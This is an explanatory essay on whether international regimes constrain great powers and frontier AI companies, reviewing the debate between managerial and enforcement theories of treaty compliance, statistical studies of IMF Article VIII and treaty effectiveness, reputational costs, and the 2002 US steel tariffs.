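# Do international regimes constrain great powers and frontier AI companies that want to act alone?

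## What it means for a regime to constrain a powerful actor

An international regime is a set of agreed rules and procedures for one area of conduct, such as trade, nuclear weapons or damage to the ozone layer. Not all regimes have an organisation to run them. States join because each gains when the others hold back, and in return they accept limits on what they may do alone. These limits usually constrain small states, since other states can punish them for a breach. It is less clear whether regimes constrain the strongest states or the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of these companies have made public promises about safety that no law obliges them to keep.

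Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether regimes change what powerful members do. Krasner (1982), in *Structural causes and regime consequences*, sorted their answers into three positions. Sceptics regard regimes as ineffectual at best, while scholars at the other extreme see them as an inherent part of the international system. A third group expects regimes to matter only under certain conditions, and therefore needs to explain what those conditions are.

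### Regimes and their members

The ozone regime is an example of rules joined to procedures. The Montreal Protocol limits the chemicals that destroy ozone. When a member falls short, reports go to an Implementation Committee, which makes recommendations, and the full meeting of the members decides on a response, which may include penalties (Meyer 2014, *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*).

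A treaty-based regime binds states under international law. States that accepted targets under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took on a legal duty to meet them. A voluntary regime consists of declared commitments with no legal duty to keep them, and companies can join one as well as states. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States, China and 84 other countries endorsed a declaration on trustworthy AI that contained no concrete commitments (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). The White House (2023) announced that eight companies, including Nvidia and IBM, had followed seven others in making voluntary commitments on the safe development of AI.

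A state or company acts unilaterally when it does something a regime forbids, or reserves for joint decision, without the consent the regime's rules require. The United States and its partners did this when they invaded Iraq in 2003 after failing to win a new United Nations Security Council resolution, although Washington maintained that earlier resolutions were enough. Action taken with allies can still be unilateral, because the term is relative to a particular regime. NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo, for example, had the consent of NATO's members but not of the Security Council.

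A great power is a state strong enough that no other state or organisation can force it to comply without taking unacceptable losses. The United States is the obvious example. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Unlike a great power, it operates under governments that can fine it or shut it down.

The members of a voluntary regime are those that have made its declaration. Treaty membership is more complicated. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the agreement on how states make and keep treaties, separates several steps that news reports often confuse.

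A state normally signs a treaty before ratifying it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing shows only that the state is willing to continue the process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the official keeper of several nuclear treaties. A signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. It accepts the treaty as binding when it ratifies it. The time between the two steps lets the government seek approval at home and pass any necessary laws. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

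Even a ratified treaty does not bind states until it enters into force, on the date or in the manner its text specifies. If the text specifies neither, the treaty enters into force once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. It then binds only the states that have consented, though other states may have the same duty under customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. A full member of a treaty-based regime is therefore a state that has ratified or acceded to a treaty in force. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention itself, which had 118 ratifications in February 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

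### Compliance without constraint

Compliance is conduct that matches the rules, whatever its cause. Constraint is the difference between what an actor does and what it would have done outside the regime. Either can easily occur without the other.

A regime constrains a state when it makes the state act differently than it otherwise would. Suppose two states have identical interests and power, but only one belongs to a trade regime that caps tariffs. A slump hits the steel industry in both, and both governments are equally tempted to impose a tariff above the cap. If neither does, the member has complied, but the regime has not constrained it, because the outsider behaved the same way without being bound. If both impose the same tariff, the member has broken the rules and the regime has again made no difference. If only the outsider imposes the tariff, the regime has constrained the member.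 The regime has also constrained the member if the outsider sets a tariff of 40 per cent and the member sets one of 15 per cent, even though the member's tariff is still above the cap and breaks the rules.

Meyer draws the same distinction, between compliance and what he calls effectiveness, and gives real cases of compliance without effectiveness. The Kyoto Protocol measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Russia's economy had collapsed since then, so by the time Russia ratified, its emissions had already fallen enormously for reasons unconnected with the treaty. In the talks on an acid rain convention, the United States argued for a standard based on the best available technology, much of which it had already installed at home. Governments write the rules they will later have to obey, and a government with foresight writes rules it can easily meet. Meyer is more concerned about the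 opposite mistake, which is to treat a breach as proof that a treaty has failed. A human rights treaty may improve a government's conduct for years while that government still falls short of the standard.

Researchers can't observe how a member state would have acted outside the regime, so they compare members with similar states that didn't join. But the members chose to join, perhaps because they already meant to follow the rules (the selection effect). Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states comply because a commitment compels them or because of the conditions that led them to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that both can be true. They studied an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments abroad. They argued that if two countries are under similar pressure,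 the one that has accepted the rule will try harder to avoid restrictions because it has staked its reputation on doing so.

### When acting alone still pays

The reasoning behind the thought experiment fits in one line. Let G be what the actor gains by going alone, C the costs it would bear whether or not it belonged to the regime, and M the membership cost, meaning the extra cost that falls on it because it is a member. The actor goes alone if

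G > C + M.

For the steel tariff, G might be the jobs and votes that the tariff saves. C would include higher steel prices for the country's own carmakers and the anger of foreign producers, who would resent the tariff whichever country imposed it. M might be retaliation that the regime authorises and a loss of trust among fellow members at the next round of talks.

Suppose the tariff is worth 100 and its ordinary costs are 60. A state outside the regime gains 40 by imposing it, so it does. If membership adds a cost of 50, a member would lose 10, so it refrains. In a worse slump, the tariff might be worth 200 with the same costs. The outsider would then gain 140 and the member 90, so both would impose it, and membership would not change the decision. If the tariff were worth only 50, neither state would impose it, and the member's compliance would owe nothing to the regime, much like Russia's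 under Kyoto.

Membership changes a yes-or-no decision only when the gain left after ordinary costs is above zero and no greater than the membership cost, M. Conduct is therefore a poor guide to the size of M. A great power may break the rules despite a large membership cost, or keep them when that cost is zero.

M is also an expected cost, so it depends on how likely a government thinks enforcement is. A membership cost of 50 could stand for an even chance of a penalty of 100. Under the same rules, a government that puts the chance at one in five will count that penalty as 20, and in the first example it will act alone because its gain exceeds the cost by 20. A penalty that a government did not expect cannot have held it back, though it may affect its next decision.

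Few choices are all or nothing, so a regime can reduce a breach without preventing it. In the severe slump, the member stood to gain 90 from the full tariff. If a smaller tariff, still over the cap, were worth 130, with ordinary costs of 30 and a membership cost of 5, the member would gain 95 from it and choose it over the full tariff. The outsider, which has no membership cost, would still choose the full tariff because it would gain 140 from that and 100 from the smaller one.

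A serious objection is that the rule treats the gain, G, as fixed. Constructivists, international relations scholars who stress norms and habits, hold that institutions shape what states want. A government that has lived with a tariff cap for thirty years may no longer regard a high tariff as an option. This influence would still count as constraint, provided the two states in the thought experiment start out alike and only one of them joins. But it would appear as a smaller G, so a tally of penalties would not include it.

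### The content of a policy and the lack of consent

The hardest part of applying the rule to real events is deciding which adverse consequences to include in M. When a state acts alone and meets resistance, others may be objecting to what it did rather than to its acting alone.

In *International Relations Theory and the Case Against Unilateralism*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) built their argument on the difference between harm that follows from a policy's content and harm that follows from pursuing it without others' consent. Most scholars at the time warned that the United States would suffer badly for acting alone: other powers would combine against it, it would forgo the gains of organised cooperation, and the order it led would lose legitimacy. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that these critics were mixing objections to the substance of American policy with objections to procedure.

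Their main illustration is the opposition to the Iraq war. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, made it clear in advance that he would work against an invasion whether or not the Security Council approved it. He was facing defeat at the polls, and his stance won back voters on the left. German resistance can therefore be attributed with some confidence to the war itself, and Council approval would not have removed it. The French government framed its opposition in terms of procedure and insisted on going through the Council. But President Jacques Chirac and most French officials also expected a long and bloody occupation that would make terrorism worse, and opposing the war was popular in France. French opposition was thus partly to the war itself and partly to acting without Council approval, and nobody can say precisely how much of it a resolution would have removed.

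We can sort them by imagining the same act with the regime's approval. Any resistance that would remain belongs in C. Only resistance that would disappear can support the claim that regimes constrain powerful actors, and some of that may still fall outside M, because people sometimes blame outsiders too for ignoring a procedure that most states accept.

Brooks and Wohlforth suspect that complaints about procedure are often really complaints about substance. They note that the war over Kosovo drew a different set of critics, and they doubt that many would have protested if President George W. Bush had unilaterally raised aid to poor countries or cut the nuclear stockpile. The conjecture is plausible, but no regime requires a state to obtain consent before giving aid, so a lack of protest over such a step is little evidence of the consequences of breaking a rule.

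Their observation that the penalty for lacking consent varies with the act is better founded. If other states come to see a unilateral step as having served everyone, the actor may lose almost no legitimacy by taking it. M therefore varies from breach to breach, and an estimate taken from an unpopular war can't be assumed to apply to a popular one.

They concluded that existing theory had failed to show that acting alone generally harms a state's interests, but allowed that such harm might exist and that better research might find it. Their later book, *World Out of Balance*, goes further. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme on emerging powers, it argues that the constraints described in theory generally do not apply to a state as dominant as the United States. Both works describe a world in which no rival came near American power, and it is unclear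 how much of their reasoning applies to a contest between the United States and China.

### The argument in four premises

A regime can stop a powerful member from doing something it would otherwise do only if four things are true of that member and that act.

1. Membership adds costs. The member must stand to lose something that an outsider doing the same thing would keep, such as trading rights, votes or the trust of its partners.

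2. The costs reach powerful members. Somebody has to be willing to impose them on an actor that can hit back. Each of the others would rather leave that job to someone else, a difficulty that Brooks and Wohlforth think especially severe for any coalition against a dominant United States.

3. The costs are large relative to the gain. The comparison is with what remains of the gain after ordinary costs. A penalty that would ruin a tariff policy may be trivial to a government that believes its survival is at stake, or to a company that expects to dominate a new industry.

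4. The actor cannot escape them by exemption or exit. A veto or a special clause can remove the cost while the member stays in, and withdrawal can remove it altogether. If the breach would cost a member 50 but leaving beforehand would cost 15, then 15 is the figure that enters its calculation. In the first tariff example that is enough to turn a loss of 10 into a gain of 25.

If any one of these premises fails in a given case, the argument fails for that case, but not necessarily for others. The same state may be constrained in a dispute over steel but free to act as it likes in a war. The premises also apply to frontier developers, though those able to penalize them are more likely to be customers, employees, investors and regulators than foreign governments.

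## Whether high compliance shows that treaties change behaviour

States appear to keep most of the treaties they join, and the strongest states are no obvious exception. If they comply because they would lose more than they gained by breaking a treaty, that supports the view that treaties constrain them. But high compliance could also mean that states rarely sign treaties they would find hard to keep. Scholars debated these two explanations in the 1990s, and others have since tried to settle the question with statistics.

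### The managerial view

For decades after the Second World War, few scholars of international relations studied compliance. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, attributes the neglect to the dominance of realists, who explain states' behaviour by power and interest. A realist expects a government to keep a treaty as long as the treaty suits it.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, started from the opposite assumption, that states tend to keep their agreements. They gave several reasons. Officials have little time to weigh costs and benefits for every decision, so a ministry normally follows the rule it already has. Governments help write the treaties they join, and negotiators try to accommodate each side's interests. Officials also accept, as most people do, that they ought to obey the law, and anyone who proposes an outright breach has a hard case to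 make inside the government.

On this view, most apparent breaches are not deliberate. Some come from ambiguous wording. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) banned import quotas, so lawyers in the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese steel producers to limit their American sales "voluntarily", and it was unclear whether this broke the rules. Other breaches happen because states are unable to comply. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals, and most of the rest were developing countries that lacked the technical means to do so. States may also fall short because their economies need years to adjust to a new rule or to a change in conditions.

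Chayes and Chayes therefore put little weight on punishment, which they considered costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They preferred to help members that lacked the capacity to comply, settle disputes over meaning, make conduct visible and press offenders to justify themselves. They also did not think a regime needs perfect obedience. American drivers exceed the speed limit on interstate highways by perhaps ten miles an hour on average, and the police mostly leave them alone. A treaty regime can likewise survive a good deal of minor cheating. Critics named this approach the managerial school because it treats a breach as a problem to manage.

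The same critics described good compliance as the school's main empirical finding. But in the 1993 article, Chayes and Chayes said nobody could verify the general level of compliance. They asked how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopted the assumption that states generally comply because they found it useful for designing treaties, so the assumption is weak evidence that treaties change behaviour.

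### Depth and the school orchestras

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but denied that this made enforcement unimportant. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music programmes do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. The players make about the same small number of mistakes in both, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

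Governments choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break. We therefore need to know how demanding the rules were before we can interpret a compliance rate. Downs and colleagues call this depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a government was going to cut a tariff from 100 to 95 per cent anyway, a treaty that requires 95 per cent has no depth for that government, and perfect compliance with it shows no constraint. If the government would have kept the tariff at 100 per cent, a treaty limit of 60 per cent has a depth of 40 percentage points, whether or not the government obeys it.

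To estimate what a state would have done without the treaty, Downs and colleagues suggest using conditions at the time of signing or projecting the earlier trend forward. They admit both estimates are crude.

An often cited piece of evidence for the managerial view, used by Chayes and Chayes, is the political scientist Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations. Keohane identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. The number may be low because American governments took their promises seriously enough that the question seldom came up, but it could also be low because they seldom made promises that were likely to become inconvenient.

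### How much punishment a tariff treaty needs

Downs and colleagues used a model of two states to show why deeper agreements need stronger penalties. Without a treaty, each state has a tariff of 100 per cent. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs by the same percentage. But they face a prisoners' dilemma, because whatever the other state does, each does better in the short run by keeping its own tariff high. It can then protect its producers while selling into the other's market on better terms.

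A state that cheats on a treaty while the other state complies makes an extra gain in that period. In the formula that Downs and colleagues use, this gain grows with the square of the tariff cut, so doubling the cut quadruples it. What a state gains per period when both keep the treaty, compared with having no treaty, grows much more slowly. The temptation to cheat is therefore slight when the cut is small but becomes great as the cut gets larger.

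The penalty for cheating is a return to high tariffs. If one state cheats, the other stops complying for a fixed number of periods, and the cheater loses B in each of them. These losses lie in the future, so the model discounts them. With a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent, a loss of 100 in the next period counts as 95 today and the same loss a period later counts as about 90. A state has no reason to cheat if

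T ≤ B × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ),

where n is the number of punishment periods. One period of punishment costs the cheater 0.95B and two cost about 1.85B. Even endless punishment costs only 19B, because losses in the distant future count for almost nothing.

A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs two periods of punishment. The temptation at that depth is therefore greater than 0.95B, since one period would otherwise be enough, and at most 1.85B. Endless punishment can support a cut of up to 37.19 per cent, where the temptation reaches 19B. A 40 per cent cut would still leave both states better off than no treaty, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

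These figures depend on the numbers that Downs and colleagues put into the model and are not estimates for any real pair of countries. A less patient government, such as one whose leader faces an early election, might have a discount factor of 0.8, and endless punishment would then amount to only 4B. The general result depends less on these numbers. If the gain from cheating grows as the rules get stricter, a penalty that protects a modest treaty will fail to protect an ambitious one.

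The penalty for breaking a treaty need not match the harm to the victim. Another government can respond by delaying an agreement on a different subject, or a domestic court can act against its own government.

The model overstates how well punishment deters cheating, because an injured state that returns to high tariffs also gives up the treaty's benefits and so has reason to forgive. Chayes and Chayes also worried that retaliation could provoke further retaliation and do more harm than the original breach. A cheater that expects its partner to reason this way will take the threat of punishment less seriously.

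Governments also have a motive to keep penalties moderate from the start. Political leaders know that they may later want to break the rules, for instance in a recession, when protecting a struggling industry would gain them more support from the industry than it would lose them among voters. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders therefore choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when the pressure is severe. A regime with such penalties would have a good compliance record but would fail to restrain its members when they most wanted to act alone.

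### Evidence from arms control, ozone and oil tankers

If Downs and colleagues are right, treaties with weak enforcement should mostly be shallow. Several Cold War agreements fit this prediction. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. The United States was not building any at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those already under construction. SALT II reduced launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both governments could comply while doing much of what they had already planned.

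Later agreements went much further. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the strategic arms reduction agreements (START) cut the warheads they covered by about 40 per cent. Neither contained a formal penalty for cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing, so Moscow might have cut its forces anyway and the treaties may be shallower than they look. This is a fair point about START, but it is less convincing for the INF treaty, which the two governments signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The reply also risks making their theory untestable, since a critic can always reclassify a deep treaty without enforcement as a shallow one after the fact. Downs and colleagues concede that they have no easy answer to this problem.

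Downs and colleagues point out that most of the early cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. They cite economists who concluded that the treaty mainly formalised cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. But the original text required only a 50 per cent cut in consumption, and within three years the parties had agreed to a complete phase-out. Chayes and Chayes consider it common and sensible for states to begin with undemanding rules and tighten them as they learn more. A shallow treaty may therefore matter because of the deeper one that follows. In trade and in European integration, deeper rules came with stronger enforcement, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

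The two sides draw opposite lessons from the same success. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and compliance was poor. In 1978 governments adopted a rule requiring new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water a ship takes on for stability. The tanks were expensive, yet nearly all owners installed them. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the proper certificate or turn it away, and that a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine. Easy detection and heavy penalties were probably both necessary, because port officials could not punish violations they could not detect, and detection without a penalty would have given owners little reason to comply.

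Downs and colleagues also dispute the claim that breaches are rarely deliberate. The great powers cheated on the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited their warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over their limit of 33,000. These governments were able to comply, and although some of the treaty's terms were vague, vagueness cannot explain why a government would announce a false size for its own ship. Governments in the GATT were also able to comply, and the most conspicuous cause of their breaches was pressure from domestic industries.

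### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

Historical cases leave a great deal to judgement. In the debate over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, researchers have tried to rely less on judgement. A state that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary transactions with other countries, such as imports, unless the Fund approves. Transitional arrangements let members postpone this commitment, so for decades some were bound and others were not, and researchers could compare the two groups.

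In a comparison published in 2000, Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments, even after she allowed for measurable differences between countries, such as economic conditions. She concluded that the legal commitment itself had an effect.

Von Stein objected that the most important differences between countries may be impossible to measure. Two countries might have similar economies, but only one has a finance minister who has privately decided to open the economy. That country accepts Article VIII and keeps payments free, while the other does neither. A researcher who sees only growth rates and trade figures will credit the treaty with the effect of the minister's decision.

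Von Stein therefore estimated two linked equations, one for whether a state accepts the article and one for whether it restricts payments. The method tests whether states that accept the article more often than their measurable features predict also restrict payments less often than predicted. If they do, some hidden factor is probably driving both, and the method removes its influence from the estimated effect of the treaty. With this correction, she found that the commitment itself did little to constrain states.

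Simmons and Hopkins responded with a different technique, called matching. They compared states that had accepted the article with states that had not but were similar on the measured variables, and excluded cases without a good match. They still found that the commitment reduced restrictions.

Matching can balance only the traits that researchers have measured, so it can't rule out the minister's private decision as an explanation. Von Stein's method can allow for such a decision, but nobody can fully test its assumptions about how hidden factors behave. The disagreement is over whether the main reasons for joining are visible in the data. The Article VIII evidence is compatible with membership having a real effect, though a smaller one than a simple comparison of members and non-members would suggest.

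### Pooling 224 studies

Article VIII is a single rule in one field. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to assess treaties across all fields in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They collected 224 quantitative studies and statistically pooled the results of 82 in a meta-analysis.

The researchers sorted treaties into six areas: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, summarised the results for governments in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. They report that studies associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, and the GATT, a trade agreement, with less.

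Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that showed promise of making treaties more effective. The team counted measures such as financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body as enforcement. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This result favours Downs and colleagues, since transparency is one of the managerial school's main remedies. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's published protocol, had already listed enforcement among the planned comparisons, so the result doesn't look like a pattern they stumbled on while searching the data.

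Another result fits Chayes and Chayes's view better. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from the date of signing found larger effects than studies that measured it from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change what governments regard as normal before any legal duty exists. But the selection effect would produce the same pattern. A government that has just decided to change its policy may sign a treaty in the same year, and the signature will then seem to have caused the change.

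The pooled figures also provide limited evidence about the size of effects. The studies measured things as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, normally an estimate divided by its standard error, which is a measure of its uncertainty. A high Z is good evidence that an effect exists, but not that it is large, because Z also depends on the amount of data. An effect of 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1 has a Z of 2. With four times as much data, the standard error would fall to about 0.5 and Z would rise to about 4, even if the effect stayed the same size.

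A low compliance rate is just as easy to misread. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier answers the title question, "Not really." The summary he wrote with Hoffman is more careful, saying that many treaties outside trade and finance either have not worked or lack rigorous studies that could show they do. A treaty with few good studies can't fairly be counted as a failure.

The selection objection also applies to the finding on enforcement. Sanctions may make states behave better, or only states that already intend to behave well may agree to rules with sanctions. The bias could also run the other way, since negotiators may add sanctions where they expect the most cheating, which would make enforcement seem less effective than it is. Pooling more studies doesn't remove a bias that many of them share. The team also tested enforcement only on treaties outside trade and finance,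 so their result can't show that penalties explain the success of trade agreements.

### What averages hide about great powers

Most of this statistical work gives every state equal weight. Suppose a treaty has 150 members. If it improves the conduct of 145 of them by 10 points and leaves the five strongest unchanged, the average improvement is 9.7 points, and the treaty appears to work for nearly everyone. If it improves the conduct of only the five strongest by 10 points, the average is 0.3 points and the treaty looks like a failure, though for an arms treaty those five might be the only members that matter.

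Poirier and Hoffman break down their results by subject and treaty design, but not by members' power. The review also covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the two-party arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. The Article VIII data have a similar gap. The United States accepted the article in 1946, and Britain, France and West Germany did so in 1961, so later research on what happens when a state changes its status draws mainly on weaker countries.

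The tariff model is also a poor fit for a great power's dealings with smaller states. Downs and colleagues note that their formula suits only states whose tariffs would be fairly similar without a treaty, and in their example the two sides can hurt each other equally. A small country that closes its market to the United States does far less damage than it would suffer if the United States did the same. The penalty for an American breach could therefore fall below the level the model requires, unless many countries act together.

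We get better evidence about a great power when we know what its government wanted to do. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop a space-based missile defence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union prohibited testing components of such a system, and the administration proposed a new reading of the text that would have allowed it. Congress insisted on the older reading. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Pentagon then set up a legal unit to check every proposed test, and the unit approved devices on the ground that limits on their power or design kept them from working as components. The administration would not have needed such rules without the treaty, so the treaty seems to have constrained a great power, with enforcement coming from the country's own legislature. The extent of the constraint is uncertain because the Pentagon wrote the rules itself and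 kept them secret, and some early devices might have been too weak to count as components anyway.

The Soviet Union faced pressure under the same treaty from outside. It built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. The Soviet government claimed for years that the radar tracked objects in space. American officials kept raising the matter and tied it to progress on future arms agreements, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes see this as a success for persistent questioning, which left the Soviet government with no excuse that anyone believed. But holding up arms agreements over the radar was also a penalty of the kind Downs and colleagues have in mind. And by 1989, when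 the Soviet government admitted the breach, Mikhail Gorbachev had his own reasons for seeking better relations with Washington.

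## Retaliation and reputation as costs of breaking the rules

No police force enforces treaties, so the consequences of breaking one depend on how the other members respond. In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman sorts their responses into reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. One breach can lead to all three, but a powerful state can withstand some of them more easily than others.

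### Three ways a breach becomes expensive

Reciprocity means that other members stop complying because the bargain no longer serves them, not because they want to punish the violator. If two countries agree to limit their catch of cod and one goes back to unlimited fishing, the other has little reason to keep limiting its own catch.

Retaliation is a penalty that the injured state imposes to make the offender change course, even though the penalty also does some harm at home. A European tariff on American motorcycles raises the price for European riders, so the European Union (EU) would normally impose one only to pressure the United States.

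Breaking a rule can also damage a state's reputation with governments that the breach did not hurt. They may decide that the state is unreliable and offer it less in the next negotiation. Guzman relies heavily on this reputational cost. According to Brewster, another legal scholar, Guzman argues that only states with good reputations receive the benefits of cooperation, and that a state puts up its reputation as collateral when it makes a legal commitment.

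Governments can retaliate against a country outside a regime too. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains what a regime adds. A discriminatory tariff would otherwise be a dispute between two governments, but under the GATT it breaks a rule that matters to every member, and the rules justify retaliation. A regime also has the same negotiators handle many issues, so a government that loses steel sales can withhold a concession on something else.

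Keohane expects this tactic, called issue linkage, to be harder between regimes than within one. If a trade ministry wants to punish a breach by holding up a monetary agreement, the finance ministry will probably object, because it would have to give up something it values for another department's benefit.

### One reputation or several

Scholars disagree most about how far reputational damage spreads. Brooks and Wohlforth quote two who think it spreads very widely. G. John Ikenberry warned that if the United States violates core rules, other states will doubt its commitment to many other agreements, until "the entire multilateral edifice crumbles". Lisa Martin argued that a government that uses international organisations only when convenient teaches others to expect broken promises, and that the organisations then become "empty shells".

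Both assume that a state has a single reputation that it carries from agreement to agreement. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argued that it has several. They describe a teenager hired to build a website who turns out to know little about programming. An employer who has just met him may decide he is untrustworthy and drop a plan to let him look after the house. An employer who has known him for years, and has seen him do other jobs well, will conclude only that he is bad at programming.

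Governments have long records with one another, so Downs and Jones expect a breach to lower trust in another agreement only if two conditions hold. The same kinds of pressure must affect the burden of keeping both agreements, and the offender must value the second agreement no more than the one it broke.

Suppose a government gains 10 a year from a fishing treaty and 40 a year from a trade treaty. A recession then raises the yearly cost of keeping each treaty to 20. The government breaks the fishing treaty, which would now leave it 10 worse off, and keeps the trade treaty, which still brings in a net 20. Its trading partners learn little, because they already knew that it valued trade more. But if the recession were bad enough to make it break the trade treaty, its fishing partners would have good reason to worry. If it had broken the fishing treaty because fish stocks collapsed, and not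 because of a recession, its trading partners would have learned nothing.

The two views therefore predict different things after a single breach, such as an illegal US tariff on steel. If the United States has one reputation, arms control negotiators and military allies will trust it less, along with its trading partners. If it has several, the doubts should mostly stay within trade and be strongest among small countries whose agreements Washington values least.

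Downs and Jones point out that United Nations officials knew the United States was behind on its dues, while NATO officials knew it had paid its NATO bills, and each group acted on its own experience. Similarly, the United States and its European allies stayed united against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia while quarrelling over banana imports.

This weakens the idea that reputation restrains great powers. When a large state breaks a promise to a small one, other large states learn little, because they assume that the offender values them more. But a small state that breaks a promise to the United States shows that it might break a promise to almost anybody. Reputation therefore protects powerful states more than weak ones, although weak states need the protection more. Downs and Jones limit this result to agreements whose benefits a member can withhold from one partner, such as trade deals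 and alliances. A breach of an environmental treaty affects every member, so the damage to the offender's reputation depends on how much it values the treaty as a whole.

They also separate reputation from issue linkage. A government worried about an unreliable partner will cut back cooperation where another breach would hurt it most, while a government using issue linkage to punish will choose the area where the offender would suffer most. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has run the GATT's rules since 1995, because of China's record on human rights. It made no similar threat about China's role in environmental or arms agreements, and most countries made no threat at all, so this looks like pressure rather than a general loss of trust.

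Brooks and Wohlforth use the theory to answer Ikenberry and Martin. They argue that if America has one reputation at the United Nations and another at the WTO, it will not directly lose cooperation at the WTO by ignoring the UN.

That is a good reply to the claim that everything would collapse, but it doesn't address the consequences of a breach within a single area. Downs and Jones acknowledge that "Reputation matters, just not so much as some might like." They expect it to matter most in trade and security, because recessions and wars affect many agreements at once. Their evidence that reputations are narrow is also weaker than it looks. They note that the literature contains almost no cases of a breach in one area ruining a state's standing in all the others, but a deal that nobody proposed for lack of trust leaves no record, and partial damage would be even harder to find.

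A change of government could also make the damage spread further. If a new president dislikes international commitments in general, the country becomes less likely to keep any of them, so a breach in one area is evidence about the rest. Downs and Jones allow for something like this when they say that countries with a wholly new form of government have not yet built up separate reputations in different areas. An election doesn't usually change a country that much, but the same reasoning may apply more weakly.

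### Outside options and issue linkage

Even if trust in other areas survives, governments can still deliberately link issues by threatening to withdraw cooperation in one area over a violation in another. But the threat has to be believable, and Brooks and Wohlforth note that the United States often suffers least when cooperation fails. Suppose the EU threatens to suspend an agreement that is worth 30 to the United States and 60 to the EU. American officials may reasonably expect the EU to back down, because it would lose twice as much. Downs and Jones likewise think that linkage works less well against larger and more powerful targets.

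The columnist Charles Krauthammer, a supporter of unilateral action, argued that when the United States shows it is ready to act alone, other countries join in because they don't want to be left behind. On this view, an occasional show of independence gets the United States better terms inside institutions.

Institutionalists, who stress the gains from organised cooperation, reply that a strong outside option also frightens potential partners. The more easily a powerful state can dominate or abandon its partners, the more they will want it to accept limits before they commit. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that this might explain why George H. W. Bush's readiness to act against Iraq in 1991 attracted a coalition, while his son's in 2003 did not. The comparison is weak, though, because only the 1991 war followed an Iraqi invasion of a neighbour.

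Brooks and Wohlforth found that case studies of American bargaining power gave conflicting results, and they suspected that this power might be impossible to measure outside a costly struggle. Two disputes over steel were struggles of this kind. In each, a president raised tariffs and the United States lost at the WTO, but only one president backed down.

### The steel tariffs of 2002

In March 2002 President George W. Bush announced three-year tariffs of up to 30 per cent on a wide range of imported steel. Dozens of American steel companies had gone bankrupt, and many steelworkers lived in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia, where elections were close. WTO rules allow temporary "safeguard" tariffs when a surge of imports seriously injures an industry. The EU, Japan, China and five other members complained that the United States had not met these conditions.

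A WTO panel ruled against President Bush's steel tariffs in July 2003, and the Appellate Body upheld the main findings on 10 November. The EU had already listed about $2.2 billion worth of American goods for tariffs starting in mid-December. The list included citrus fruit, an important product of Florida, which had decided the previous presidential election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, more than a year early.

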